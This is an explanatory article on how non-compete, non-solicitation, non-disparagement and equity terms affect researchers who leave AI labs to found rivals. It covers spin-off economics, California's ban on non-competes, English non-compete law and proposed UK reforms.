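# Non-competes, non-disparagement agreements and equity terms: how they affect the founding of rival AI labs

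## How do rival AI labs split off, and which contract terms can hinder them?

Contracts between AI companies and their staff contain terms that still apply after employees leave. Non-compete clauses limit where former employees may work, non-disparagement agreements limit what they may say about the company, and equity terms determine how much of their share-based pay they keep. These terms matter in AI because several leading companies are spin-off labs, meaning AI labs whose founders left another AI lab that neither owns nor sponsors the new one.

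Rival labs can form by fission, in which a group leaves an organisation together and founds a competitor. The best-known example is Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, whose founders came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI announced in its *organizational update* of December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving and that he and a "handful" of colleagues were planning a new project.

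Some founders of spin-off labs left their previous employers because they disagreed about safety. If contracts make leaving expensive, fewer such groups will leave. People disagree about whether that would make AI development safer or more dangerous.

### From disagreement to working lab

A split goes through roughly six steps. Some employees come to disagree with their lab's leaders. A group of them agrees to leave. They resign, recruit more staff, raise money, and get a working lab running, with its own computing power and models in training.

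Many disagreements never get past the first step. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a rebellion inside frontier companies. The later steps overlap. Kevin Roose of The Atlantic interviewed more than 150 people for an account of the OpenAI split. A Chinese summary of that account, 量子位's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), says the seven people who resigned together had already used a secret chat group to work out which researchers to take, where to find money and how many GPUs (the chips that train AI models) they would need. Commenters on *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a forum thread about the split, used LinkedIn profiles to trace further departures into the following February. A contract term that only takes effect on resignation therefore comes too late to stop the planning, but it can still hold back colleagues who would have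 followed.

Unlike founding a lab, joining an existing one requires no fundraising and doesn't change the number of labs. For example, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, two senior Google researchers, left for OpenAI and Anthropic within the same week.

People also leave labs alone, some of them so that they can speak publicly. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post that drew 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. A lone critic mainly has to worry about a non-disparagement agreement, while a group of founders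 has to worry about nearly all the contract terms.

### The contract terms

Amodei's group and OpenAI code-named their separation talks "The Divorce". According to 量子位, they discussed how many staff could leave, how long the two sides would be barred from poaching each other's staff, whether those leaving could take internal research material, and whether either side could publicly criticise the other. Employment contracts often settle such points in advance, through the terms below.

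| Term | What it is | Where in a split it bites |
|---|---|---|
| Vesting | The gradual earning of granted shares, usually over about four years of employment | Agreeing to go: unvested shares stay behind |
| Cliff | A first period of employment during which no shares vest at all | Agreeing to go, for recent hires |
| Profit participation unit | The form of equity OpenAI gave its staff before its 2025 restructuring: a claim on future profits in place of ordinary stock | Agreeing to go: the holder has to guess what the claim is worth and whether it is safe |
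| Tender offer | An organised sale in which staff of a private company may sell shares to investors or to the company | Agreeing to go: people may wait for the next sale, then find it easier to leave with cash in hand |
| Clawback | The employer's taking back of pay or shares that the employee has already earned | Resignation |
| Forfeiture-for-competition clause | A term that lets people compete after leaving but takes away shares or deferred pay if they do | Resignation, once the plan is to found a rival |
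| Non-compete clause | A promise not to work for or found a competitor for a set time after leaving an employer | From resignation on: the founders cannot start |
| Garden leave | A period in which a departing employee still draws pay but may not work for anyone else | Between resignation and any work on the new lab |
| Non-solicitation clause | A promise not to recruit former colleagues, or not to approach former customers, after leaving | Recruiting |
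| Non-disparagement clause | A promise not to criticise the employer, even with true statements or public information | Recruiting and fundraising, when founders have to explain why they left |
| Confidentiality agreement | A promise not to reveal the employer's non-public information; it does not by itself forbid criticism | Fundraising and building the lab |
| Trade secret | Valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that the law protects from misuse | Building the lab, where reuse of the old lab's methods can bring a lawsuit |

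A non-compete clause forbids former employees from competing, where the law allows that, while a forfeiture-for-competition clause lets them compete but makes them give up money or equity if they do. Founders with rich backers may be able to afford that loss, but if a court orders them to stop work under a non-compete, they can only wait or settle with their old employer.

### The decision as an inequality

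For each person the choice comes down to a comparison. A person goes if the expected gain from the new lab, in money and in conviction, exceeds the equity given up, the cost of delay and the legal risk:

M + C > E + D + L

M is the money the person expects to make at the new lab, allowing for the chance that it fails, minus the salary and future grants they would get by staying. C is the value they place on working on what they believe in, or on no longer working on what they think is wrong. E is the equity they lose by leaving. D is what they lose during any time they must sit out, and L is the chance of a lawsuit multiplied by what it would cost them.

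In an invented example, a researcher who leaves would lose $8 million in unvested shares and $1 million through a short delay, and would face a 5% chance of a lawsuit costing $20 million, which adds another $1 million. The expected cost of leaving is therefore $10 million. If the expected financial gain is $6 million, the researcher leaves only if conviction is worth more than $4 million to them. If a non-compete clause raises the cost of delay to $4 million, conviction has to be worth more than $7 million, and a half-convinced colleague who would have left without the clause now stays. Higher costs thus change who leaves as well as how many, because those who still go have strong convictions or very generous investors.

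For AI labs, M and C depend on who else is going, since a lab with five strong engineers is a better bet than a lab with one. If a large unvested grant holds back the one person everybody wants to work with, the others may stay too, even though they would lose little under their own contracts by leaving. A non-solicitation clause can similarly keep colleagues from following, because it makes it harder for the founders to ask them, even though it takes nothing from those who leave.

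An existing rival can pay a recruit for lost equity in cash or in shares that already have a market value, while a new lab mostly has its own untested shares to offer. So equity terms that apply to every departure probably push people towards established competitors more than towards founding a new lab.

### Why employees leave to found competitors

Economists studied this kind of departure long before AI labs existed. Klepper and Thompson (2010), in *Disagreements and intra-industry spinoffs*, argue that spin-offs arise when employees and managers disagree about what is worth doing. In earlier theories, employees mostly left with a discovery they had kept to themselves, an idea worth less to the employer than to a start-up, or know-how they had picked up on the job.

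*Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, the working-paper version (Klepper and Thompson, 2009), sets out the model. A firm picks a strategy x and tries to get as close as possible to an unknown best strategy θ. The firm's value is A − (x − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss in value. Several managers each see noisy evidence about θ and tell one another what they conclude. The firm then adopts an average of their views, weighted by each manager's influence.

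Take one manager and call the gap between that manager's best guess and the firm's actual strategy Δ. In this manager's eyes the firm is throwing away Δ² of expected value. If k is the cost of organising a new firm, the manager leaves as soon as

Δ² ≥ k

This is a simplified version of the inequality above, with conviction on the left and costs on the right. The gap is squared, so doubling the cost of leaving raises the disagreement a person will tolerate by only about 41%. In the model, a higher k still lowers the rate of spin-offs at every age of the parent firm. Klepper and Thompson mention non-compete clauses and intellectual-property lawsuits as tools parent firms use against spin-offs, but leave them out of the model. Counting such terms as part of k is an extension, though a natural one. Klepper and Thompson also ignore the value of waiting to see whether the disagreement resolves,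 which would keep some people at the firm a little longer.

Klepper and Thompson (2005) noted in *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* that rational people who talk to each other should end up agreeing, so a model of spin-offs based on disagreement has to explain why managers still disagree. They later assumed that one manager has better information than the others, who cannot tell and so keep giving that manager's views too little weight. In this model, a manager who makes all the decisions never leaves, because the firm already does what he or she wants. Losing influence makes a manager more likely to leave, which fits the finding that spin-offs cluster around takeovers and the arrival of new chief executives.

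The theory draws on the histories of car, semiconductor and laser firms. At Olds Motor Works, the first great American car firm, Ransom Olds fought with the Smith family, who controlled the company, over whether to build larger cars and how to reduce defects. The fight forced him out in 1904, and he founded Reo. The head of sales and the chief engineer left two years later, after the Smiths withdrew support at the last minute for a four-cylinder car the two had proposed.

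Fairchild Semiconductor began in 1957, when eight top employees left their previous firm. It later produced 24 spin-offs. Two groups left in 1961 because its head of research, Gordon Moore, did not see the full potential of integrated circuits, and in 1968 Moore himself left with Robert Noyce to found Intel. In lasers, a research manager at Spectra-Physics thought a miniature version of one of its lasers had more promise than the company believed. He left to help found Uniphase, whose work led to hand-held scanners.

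These accounts are limited as evidence because they cover mainly prominent spin-offs and rest partly on the testimony of founders, who have an incentive to say they left over ideas. Money also played a part for Charles Sporck, who left Fairchild for National Semiconductor and was frustrated by meagre stock options. *Jewels in the crown*, a study of why employees become founders, warns that theories in this field, including those based on financial reward, do not always match the evidence.

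The people who leave are not always the ones with the new idea. Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, point to many spin-offs whose founders wanted to continue something the parent was abandoning. The OpenAI split partly fits this pattern, since the departing group told the company that its project would probably involve less product development and more research. But the motives were mixed. In *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, another summary of Roose's account, 龙 writes that Amodei left because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, and distrust is hard to express as a distance between two strategies.

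### Labs as parents and offspring

*The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* (Klepper, 2009) describes spin-offs in terms of "organizational reproduction and heredity". Successful firms produce more spin-offs, and the spin-offs resemble their parent firms. If the same applies to AI, a lab that splits passes on people, methods and beliefs to the new one, and anything that makes splitting off harder leads to fewer new labs.

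Klepper found that spin-offs made up 48% of the 112 car firms that started in the Detroit area and 15% of those that started elsewhere. Nearly all of Silicon Valley's chip firms descended from Fairchild in some way, and 92% of new integrated-circuit producers there began with the advanced type of chip that Fairchild had pioneered, compared with 47% elsewhere. Spin-offs of leading chip firms were 84% less likely to exit in any given year than other entrants. That figure overstates their advantage, because Klepper could only trace the parentage of firms large enough to appear in a sales ranking.

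*Scaling Production*, a later paper on Detroit, questions Klepper's explanation because of two anomalies and notes that his analysis relies mainly on how long firms survived. That dispute is about why the car industry gathered in one city, so it doesn't settle whether quarrels produce new firms.

The comparison with biological reproduction is also weak for AI labs because researchers need outside resources to start a lab, whereas an organism can reproduce with what it has. Klepper and Thompson found that founders in cars and semiconductors could rarely finance their own firms, and a frontier lab needs far more capital than a car workshop did. Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati founded in February 2025, had raised $2 billion by July of that year. Investors and suppliers of computing power therefore influence how many new labs are founded, and if they are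 eager enough, they can compensate founders for much of the equity they lose by leaving.

Labs also inherit traits less neatly than organisms do. A group that leaves over safety takes the old lab's methods but rejects some of its beliefs, so the trait that matters most here may not carry over. Some labs also have several parents. Ineffable Intelligence, a company valued at $5 billion, added six "cofounders" from Google DeepMind, the AI firm InstaDeep and a venture capital firm (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

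Many founders leave for reasons other than safety. Ineffable wants to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for its game-playing systems. Four Google researchers, including Sanjay Ghemawat, left to start Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up scientific research, according to *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup* (Kumar, 2026). If leaving were easier, there would be more labs like these as well as more labs founded over safety concerns.

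## Why can an employee in California leave to found a competitor?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, and California courts do not enforce ordinary non-compete clauses against employees. Someone who resigns from a California lab can start a competitor immediately, so D, the loss from sitting out, is close to zero.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* voids any contract that keeps someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. The contract is void only "to that extent", so a judge can strike out a non-compete clause and leave a confidentiality agreement in the same contract in force.

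### From 1872 to *Edwards*

Under older judge-made law, a contract could keep people from practising their trade as long as its terms were reasonable. California passed a statute on these contracts in 1872. The commissioners responsible for the code complained that recent decisions had allowed such restraints to a "dangerous extent", as Justice Liu recounts in the California Supreme Court's 2020 ruling in *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen, Inc*. They singled out two cases in which judges had upheld promises not to run competing boats. In 1941 the legislature moved the statute almost unchanged into the Business and Professions Code.

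The commissioners probably intended something less radical than the rule that grew out of their work. In the same note they approved of two decisions that used the old reasonableness test, including one that had upheld a non-compete. Over the following decades, judges generally upheld reasonable restrictions between businesses, such as a merchant's promise to buy whiskey from only one distillery, but struck down non-competes for departing employees without asking whether they were reasonable.

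The leading modern case is *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, had promised not to work for or solicit certain clients for a limited time after leaving. When the bank HSBC took over part of the business, it offered him a job on condition that he give up his legal claims against Andersen. In return, Andersen would release him from the non-compete. Edwards refused. Andersen fired him, HSBC withdrew its offer, and he sued.

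Andersen argued that the statute forbids only contracts that shut a person out of a profession completely, and that it allows milder limits if they are reasonable. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had partly accepted this view. Its "narrow restraint" exception allowed clauses that barred someone from only a small part of their field. Many employers relied on that exception when they wrote limited clauses, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Supreme Court Affirms Ban on Noncompetition and Nonsolicitation Agreements* (2008).

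The California Supreme Court rejected both the exception and Andersen's argument. A non-compete is void if it would restrain an employee in any way from working for another employer, according to *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen LLP* by GMSR, whose lawyers represented Edwards. Proskauer's *Noncompetes Are D.O.A. In Calif* (2008) adds that merely using an unenforceable non-compete can expose an employer to a claim for interfering with the employee's prospects.

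Under the narrow exception, an AI lab could have barred former researchers from working on large language models and argued that these were only a small part of computing, but such a clause is void after *Edwards*.

In *Ixchel*, a case between two drug companies, the court held that restrictions in contracts between businesses are void only if they are unreasonable. Fenwick's *CA Supreme Court Articulates Rule of Reason for Business Contracts* notes that the judges made clear they were not weakening the rule for employees.

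### The 2024 laws and their reach

Employers kept putting void clauses into contracts. They risked little by doing so, and employees who did not know the law, or could not afford a lawsuit, might obey. The findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023), or SB 699, cite research that California employers still had staff sign clauses that were "clearly void and unenforceable". SB 699 and a companion law, AB 1076, took effect in January 2024 and make this practice riskier for employers.

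The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1076* (2023) codifies the *Edwards* ruling in section 16600. Non-competes in employment are void "no matter how narrowly tailored", unless one of the statute's exceptions applies, and an employer breaks the law by including one in a contract. Employers whose contracts contained void clauses had until 14 February 2024 to notify each affected person, individually and in writing, that the clause was void, including former staff who had worked for them after 1 January 2022.

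Employers that failed to send the notice face civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AB 1076 and Noncompete Agreements* (2023). If each missing notice counts as one violation, a lab that failed to notify 1,000 affected people would owe at most $2.5 million, a small sum for a frontier lab.

Under SB 699, current, former and prospective employees can sue to enforce the ban. They can seek an injunction, damages or both, and recover their legal fees if they win. A contract that the ban voids is unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed", and an employer may not try to enforce it even if the job was outside California. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 699 (Caballero)* listed no opposition to the bill.

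How much effect the law has outside California is unsettled. Littler's *California Reaches Across State Lines* describes it as extending the ban on non-competes to contracts and jobs elsewhere. The legislature's findings mention people who seek work in California and California employers who want to hire them, but the binding text is not limited to them. Read literally, it would void the non-compete of a researcher who works in Austin for a Texas company and founds a rival there. A Texas judge would be unlikely to accept that, and the US Constitution limits how far one state can regulate conduct in another.

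Disputes are more likely over people who move to California from another state. In *DraftKings v. Hermalyn* (2024), a betting company executive who had signed a non-compete under Massachusetts law took a job with a rival in California and invoked California's ban. A federal appeals court in Boston applied Massachusetts law and upheld an order that kept him from competing anywhere in the United States for a year. A researcher who moves from Boston to San Francisco to found a lab therefore cannot count on SB 699 if the old employer sues in Massachusetts.

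People who already live and work in California are much safer. Section 925 of the state's Labor Code lets them cancel a term in their employment contract that subjects them to another state's law or courts, unless their own lawyer helped negotiate that term. The exception could matter for star researchers, who are the employees most likely to bring a lawyer.

### Founders who sell their company

California law still allows some non-competes. They can bind people who sell a business (section 16601), partners who leave or dissolve a partnership (section 16602), and members of a limited liability company (LLC) when it dissolves or their interest in it ends (section 16602.5).

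The exception for sellers exists because the buyer of a business pays partly for goodwill, meaning its reputation and the loyalty of its customers. If the seller could immediately open a rival and win those customers back, the buyer would lose much of the goodwill they paid for. Section 16601 therefore allows owners who sell the goodwill, or all of their shares, to promise the buyer not to carry on a similar business. The promise can cover the area where the business operated and last as long as the buyer continues it there.

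California's exception for people who sell a business can apply to an AI founder. Suppose a large lab buys a researcher's start-up and hires the researcher. Employees are free to compete after resigning, but the researcher may have signed a valid non-compete as a seller in the purchase agreement. If the lab has customers all over the world, it can argue that the non-compete covers a very large area. Two years later, the researcher might still be barred from founding a rival lab, even though a colleague who never sold the lab a business could leave to found one.

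Judges check that a real sale took place before applying the sale-of-business exception. In *Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson* (1984), a medical group had required a doctor to buy shares and sell them back when he left, and the court treated the arrangement as a sham. But in *Vacco Industries v. Van Den Berg* (1992), a court enforced a non-compete against an executive who had owned only 3% of a company and sold his stake when a buyer took over the company. An ordinary employee who sells some shares in a tender offer keeps the rest and probably transfers no goodwill, so the exception should not apply.

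Labs also absorb start-ups by licensing their technology and hiring their staff, as Google did with Character.AI in 2024. The validity of a founder's non-compete after such a deal depends largely on whether the founder sold shares as part of it. A company that pays its staff in LLC units might try to treat every departing employee as a departing member, but judges would probably be sceptical after *Bosley*.

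### Loyalty and confidentiality

Employees owe their employer loyalty while they work there, and section 16600 does not change that. In *Techno Lite v. Emcod* (2020), a California appeals court upheld two employees' promise not to compete during their employment. They had been running a rival business on the side.

In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), the California Supreme Court accepted that company officers may make plans for a rival before they resign. But it held that Judson Glen, the president of a legal publisher, had breached his duty to the company. While still in office, he secretly helped a competitor recruit its staff, passed on information about their pay, and misled the company about the danger of losing them.

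Colleagues may lawfully talk about leaving, even in a secret chat like the one Amodei's group had, and may agree to go together. Judging by Glen's case, managers risk liability when they use the employer's private information about its staff to choose whom to recruit, or lie to the employer to protect the plan. Senior people run a greater risk because officers owe their company stricter duties than ordinary employees do.

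Confidentiality duties continue after an employee leaves, though they are narrower than many contracts suggest. In the California Court of Appeal case *AMN Healthcare, Inc. v. Aya Healthcare Services, Inc.* (2018), the staffing company AMN accused former recruiters of exploiting confidential information "other than trade secrets". The court held that AMN could not use this claim to keep people from their profession, even if they were using confidential information. AMN's disloyalty claim against one recruiter also failed, partly because the duty she had allegedly broken came from her contract, so AMN could sue only for breach of that contract.

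Two years later, in *Brown v. TGS Management*, another panel of the same court struck down confidentiality terms so broad that they would have kept a quantitative trader out of his field. A lab that labelled everything its researchers know about training models as confidential would face the same objection, though it could still sue over trade secrets.

### Taking colleagues along

A split needs a group, so non-solicitation clauses matter here too, and the law on them is less certain than the law on non-competes.

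For three decades employers relied on *Loral v. Moyes* (1985). Moyes, a former executive, had promised his old company not to raid its staff. He became president of a competitor and offered jobs to two of the old company's key executives. The judges let the company's suit go ahead because they thought the promise was reasonable and hardly affected the staff: "All they lose is the option of being contacted by him first." Littler's *Other Shoe Drops* explains that, under the usual reading of *Moyes*, someone bound by such a clause could consider applications from former colleagues but could not ask for them. This would hinder a famous researcher less than an unknown one, because a famous researcher can attract applications just by announcing a new lab.

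*AMN* weakened clauses that bar former employees in California from recruiting their old colleagues. AMN placed travel nurses, who were formally its own employees, in hospitals for 13 weeks at a time. Four of its recruiters moved to a competitor, Aya, and AMN alleged that three of them had taken nurses with them. The recruiters' contracts forbade them to solicit any AMN employee for at least a year after leaving. The California Court of Appeal held the clause void and upheld an order that stopped AMN from enforcing it against former employees in California. AMN also had to pay $169,000 in legal fees, according to Seyfarth's *California Appellate Panel Affirms Injunction Blocking Use of Employee Non-Solicitation Provision* (2018).

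The judges doubted that *Moyes* was still good law, because it rested on a reasonableness test and *Edwards* had since rejected such tests for employees. They added that they would have ruled the same way even if *Moyes* still applied, because the defendants' job was recruiting nurses and the clause kept them from doing it. A one-year ban would cover at least four assignments for any given nurse.

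Employers could still argue from *Moyes*, because the judges had only doubted it and had also pointed to differences in its facts. FordHarrison's *Non-Compete News* (2018) suggested that later courts might confine the ruling to staffing companies. That would hurt AI founders, because a research director does not recruit for a living and looks much more like Moyes than like a recruiter of nurses.

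Federal trial judges in Northern California have since read *AMN* broadly. In *Barker v. Insight Global* (2019), the judge declined to limit it to recruiters. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a self-driving-car company sued former staff who had gone to a rival, and the judge held the company's clause against soliciting colleagues void. *WeRide* is the closest of these cases to a split at an AI lab, but federal rulings do not bind California's state courts. When two state appeals panels disagree, a state trial judge may follow either. The California Supreme Court did not decide in *Edwards* whether clauses against soliciting colleagues are valid, because Edwards had not challenged that part of his contract.

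A lab that sued over such a clause today would probably lose. It would have to defend a 1985 ruling against the reasoning of *Edwards*, and it might have to pay the other side's legal fees under SB 699. AB 1076 doesn't settle the matter because it addresses non-compete clauses, and Greenberg Traurig thinks its notice requirement probably applies only to them.

The old lab could also try suing the new one for hiring away its staff. Most American tech workers are employed at will, so either side can end the job at any time. In California, a competitor may offer them more money or better terms, and it is liable for hiring them away only if it does something independently wrongful. Liu extended this rule in *Ixchel* from employment to other at-will contracts.

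Two labs can also agree not to hire each other's employees, as OpenAI and Amodei's group discussed doing during their separation. Since January 2024, section 16600 has expressly covered contracts that restrain someone who is not a party to them, such as an engineer whom two labs have agreed not to recruit. Under *Ixchel*, however, reasonable restrictions between businesses can be valid, so a lab could still try to defend a no-hire agreement as reasonable.

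OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday, November 17, 2023. By Monday, Microsoft had offered him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, a new AI research group to run. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave and join them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Altman returned as chief executive within days.

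No non-compete prevented staff in California from joining Microsoft, and OpenAI could not have won a case against Microsoft merely for making them an offer. In a state that enforces non-competes, the board could have asked a judge to block at least the most senior signatories from joining, which might have been enough for it to defy their threat to leave. The episode is weaker evidence about founding a new lab, because Microsoft already had money, computing power and a licence to OpenAI's technology.

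### Before and after resigning

A research manager at a San Francisco lab might want to found a rival with four colleagues. She should first check whether she signed an agreement as the seller of an earlier start-up, since that could contain a valid non-compete. If she didn't, she can see a lawyer, register a company and talk to investors while still in her job, as long as she does it in her own time and reveals nothing confidential. The lab may still fire her if it finds out.

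An employee may not start the rival's actual work while still employed. Training a model for the new company would breach her duty of loyalty, and the result might belong to her employer. Section 2870 of the Labor Code protects inventions that employees make entirely on their own time and with their own equipment, but not if the invention relates to the employer's business. Almost anything a researcher at an AI lab could invent that would be useful to a competitor would also relate to the lab's business.

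A departing employee also should not take files. Before resigning, one of the AMN recruiters emailed a company document about her nurses to her personal account. AMN also lost its trade-secret claim over that document, but an AI lab would find it far easier to show that its training code was valuable and secret.

An employee who agrees with four peers to leave together is fairly safe, but going through her own team's pay records to decide whom to approach is close to what Glen did. She would do better to wait until she has left before approaching the rest of the team.

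An employee in California can resign and start a lab the next day to build a directly competing model. She can probably invite former colleagues to join, even if she once promised not to, and she can certainly consider them if they apply. If the old lab threatens her with a non-compete, she can sue it. She must still keep the old lab's secrets, and her unvested shares are a separate problem. If a co-founder works in the old lab's London office under an English contract, an English judge may well enforce the non-compete in it.

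## What happens where non-competes can be enforced?

English judges enforce some non-competes, so a researcher who resigns from a London lab to found a rival may have to wait months before starting. London is the main case because Google DeepMind has its headquarters there.

### The English test

Under English law, a non-compete, like any clause that restrains someone's trade, is void unless the employer shows that it reasonably protects a legitimate interest. Pipon, of the law firm Boyes Turner, gives customer connections and trade secrets as examples of such interests. The clause cannot last longer or cover more kinds of work than is needed to protect the interest.

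An employer's wish for fewer competitors is not a legitimate interest. In *Herbert Morris v Saxelby* (1916), the House of Lords refused to enforce a seven-year restriction on an engineer who had worked for a maker of lifting machinery, because the skill and general knowledge he had gained there were his own. By that reasoning, researchers who leave a lab may use their general skill at training large models, but not an unpublished result about how to train them. The two are hard to separate, and a lab can rarely see what a former researcher reveals at a new company. English judges therefore accept that a confidentiality agreement may not be enough, and that a temporary ban on competing can be reasonable.

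*Dyson v Pellerey* (2016) is probably the closest case to AI research. The Court of Appeal upheld a 12-month non-compete against a Dyson engineer who knew about a secret project and wanted to join Tesla. A lab could make a similar argument about a researcher who knows how its next model works.

Courts can also sometimes save a badly drafted non-compete by deleting the part that goes too far. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), a six-month clause barred an executive recruiter from being "interested" in any competing business, which would have stopped her from owning even a few shares in one. The UK Supreme Court found this too broad, but it deleted the offending words and kept the rest of the clause.

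That ruling came almost two years after the six months had ended. Disputes like this usually depend on whether a judge grants an interim injunction, an order that lasts until trial. A founder who loses at that stage may be barred from competing for much of the restricted period before a court decides whether the clause was valid.

Many people never challenge their non-competes in court. The British government's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) notes that the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs, which can lead people to obey clauses that a court would probably strike down. In a YouGov survey it cites, around half of respondents thought their employer would be likely or very likely to enforce a non-compete. English employers also face few constraints on putting void clauses into contracts, whereas doing so is illegal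 in California.

### How the waiting periods add up

A departing employee in London can face two waiting periods in a row. The first is the notice period, when the contract is still running and the employer can put the person on garden leave. The non-compete starts once the contract ends. Employers in France, Germany and Italy must pay people during a non-compete, but English law has no such rule.

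Under a contract with six months' notice and a six-month non-compete, a researcher who resigns on 1 January stops being an employee on 1 July and can found a competitor the following January. Many contracts subtract garden leave from the non-compete, so a researcher who spent the whole notice period on garden leave would be free on 1 July. Without such a term, a judge could still refuse to enforce a non-compete on top of a very long garden leave, though in *Credit Suisse v Armstrong* (1996) the Court of Appeal suggested this would be exceptional.

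In the inequality M + C > E + D + L, pay during garden leave removes most of the lost salary from D. It doesn't reduce the harm from starting late, which is probably the larger part of D for a founder, since competitors keep training models in the meantime and investors may put their money elsewhere.

Waiting periods are harder on groups than on individuals. If two engineers are free after six months and the well-known scientist they want to work with is free after twelve, they can start without the scientist, wait another six months, or take other jobs. A would-be founder on garden leave is still an employee with duties of loyalty, so recruiting colleagues during that time is risky. After the leave ends, a non-solicitation clause can keep the founder from approaching senior colleagues for some months more. English judges apply the same reasonableness test to these clauses as to non-competes,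 and often uphold them.

### Google DeepMind's terms

Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used non-competes for some of its British staff. According to former employees, six months was common for people who worked directly on Google's Gemini models, and some senior researchers faced a year. Some spent that time on full pay without working. Press accounts did not always distinguish garden leave from a non-compete that follows it, although the difference determines which terms a new law on non-competes would affect.

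Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair about their notice periods and non-competes. He urged people not to sign contracts with such terms. De Freitas had an interest in saying so because he was recruiting for a competitor, but he had also heard the complaints first-hand.

Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively, because the work is sensitive, to protect its legitimate interests. The English test for enforcing a non-compete also uses the phrase "legitimate interests". Google's claim about market standards is plausible as far as length is concerned, since the Department for Business and Trade puts the typical non-compete at around six months, and six and twelve months were the most common lengths in a survey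 of businesses.

Staff complained that a year is too long in AI, since few employers want to hire someone who can't start for a year and a researcher's knowledge goes stale. The second point could also help them in court, because if a lab's secrets lose most of their value within six months, a 12-month restraint protects little in its second half and is harder to call reasonable. Google could answer that some secrets last longer, such as plans for models that are still a year from release. Under existing law, judges are likely to accept more than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances, so DeepMind's longest reported terms stop about where the legal risk rises sharply. Paying people during the restraint also makes it easier to defend.

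### The government's options

British governments have considered reforming non-competes for a decade. According to CMS's *UK Government re-opens the potential for legislating on employee non-compete clauses*, a 2016 call for evidence ended with the conclusion that such restrictions were a "valuable and necessary tool" for employers. The government consulted again in 2020, and in May 2023 the Conservative government announced a three-month cap on non-competes but never put it into law.

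On 26 November 2025, the Labour government reopened the question of non-compete reform in a working paper from the Department for Business and Trade. The department estimates that about 5 million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete. The paper asked for views on several options, which would have very different effects on a highly paid researcher at a large lab.

| Option | Likely effect on a highly paid researcher at a large London lab |
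|---|---|
| A cap on length, for example three months | Can compete three months after the contract ends |
| A cap that depends on the employer's size, for example three months above 250 employees and six months below | Three months; staff of a small spin-off lab could face six |
| A ban on all non-competes in employment contracts | No non-compete, but notice and garden leave remain |
| A ban below a salary threshold | Probably none, because the researcher earns too much |
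| A ban below a threshold and a three-month cap above it | Can compete three months after the contract ends |

The department acknowledged that a threshold set to protect low-paid workers would do less for innovation, because it would exclude the most skilled people. It saw combining a threshold with a cap as a way to reach tech and AI, where it had heard that non-competes hold back competition. The size-based cap would help founders leave a large company to start a lab, but it would also let them bind their own dissenting staff for twice as long as the large company could.

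The government appears to have abandoned an earlier idea to make employers pay people for the length of the non-compete, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). Such a requirement would have changed little for DeepMind researchers who already receive pay while they wait. The department also asked whether new limits should cover "wider workplace contracts", which could include shareholder agreements and equity grant documents, according to White & Case's *UK government launches consultation on options for reform of non-compete clauses*. If the law covered only employment contracts, a lab could try moving its restrictions into the share documents.

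The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, responded in February 2026 to the *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts*. It supported banning non-competes for workers paid below a threshold and limiting their length for those paid above it. In the CMA's research, about 26% of workers believed they had a non-compete, and another 23% were unsure. In information and communication technology, over 40% believed they had one.

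The CMA opposed a blanket ban partly because well-paid people can negotiate and can afford a few months without work. That justifies less concern about a senior researcher's income, but it doesn't address the delay or loss of new competitors. The evidence that well-paid people negotiate is also weak. In a 2022 survey that the CMA cites, 90% of employees who knew about their non-compete before signing did not negotiate it, and that figure covers employees in general, not star researchers.

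### The founders' letter and Burnham's promise

On 29 September 2026, a group of founders published an open letter called "Free to Start and Scale". Inherent Laboratories, an AI start-up whose founders came from Google DeepMind, posted it online. Its 22 signatories included the heads of the AI companies ElevenLabs and Synthesia, according to *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth* (Koopman, 2026). Venture capital firms such as Index Ventures also backed the letter.

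The signatories wanted ministers to ban long restrictions on former employees and to curb extended notice periods and garden leave. They warned that a law against only non-competes could push companies towards other ways of holding staff. They also explained that companies would not give up these terms voluntarily, because each would like to hire freely from the others but none wants to release its own staff while competitors hold on to theirs. The signatories' support for reform is unsurprising, since they gain from easier hiring and none of them has a workforce the size of Google's to lose. But the rules they asked for would also make it easier for their own employees to leave.

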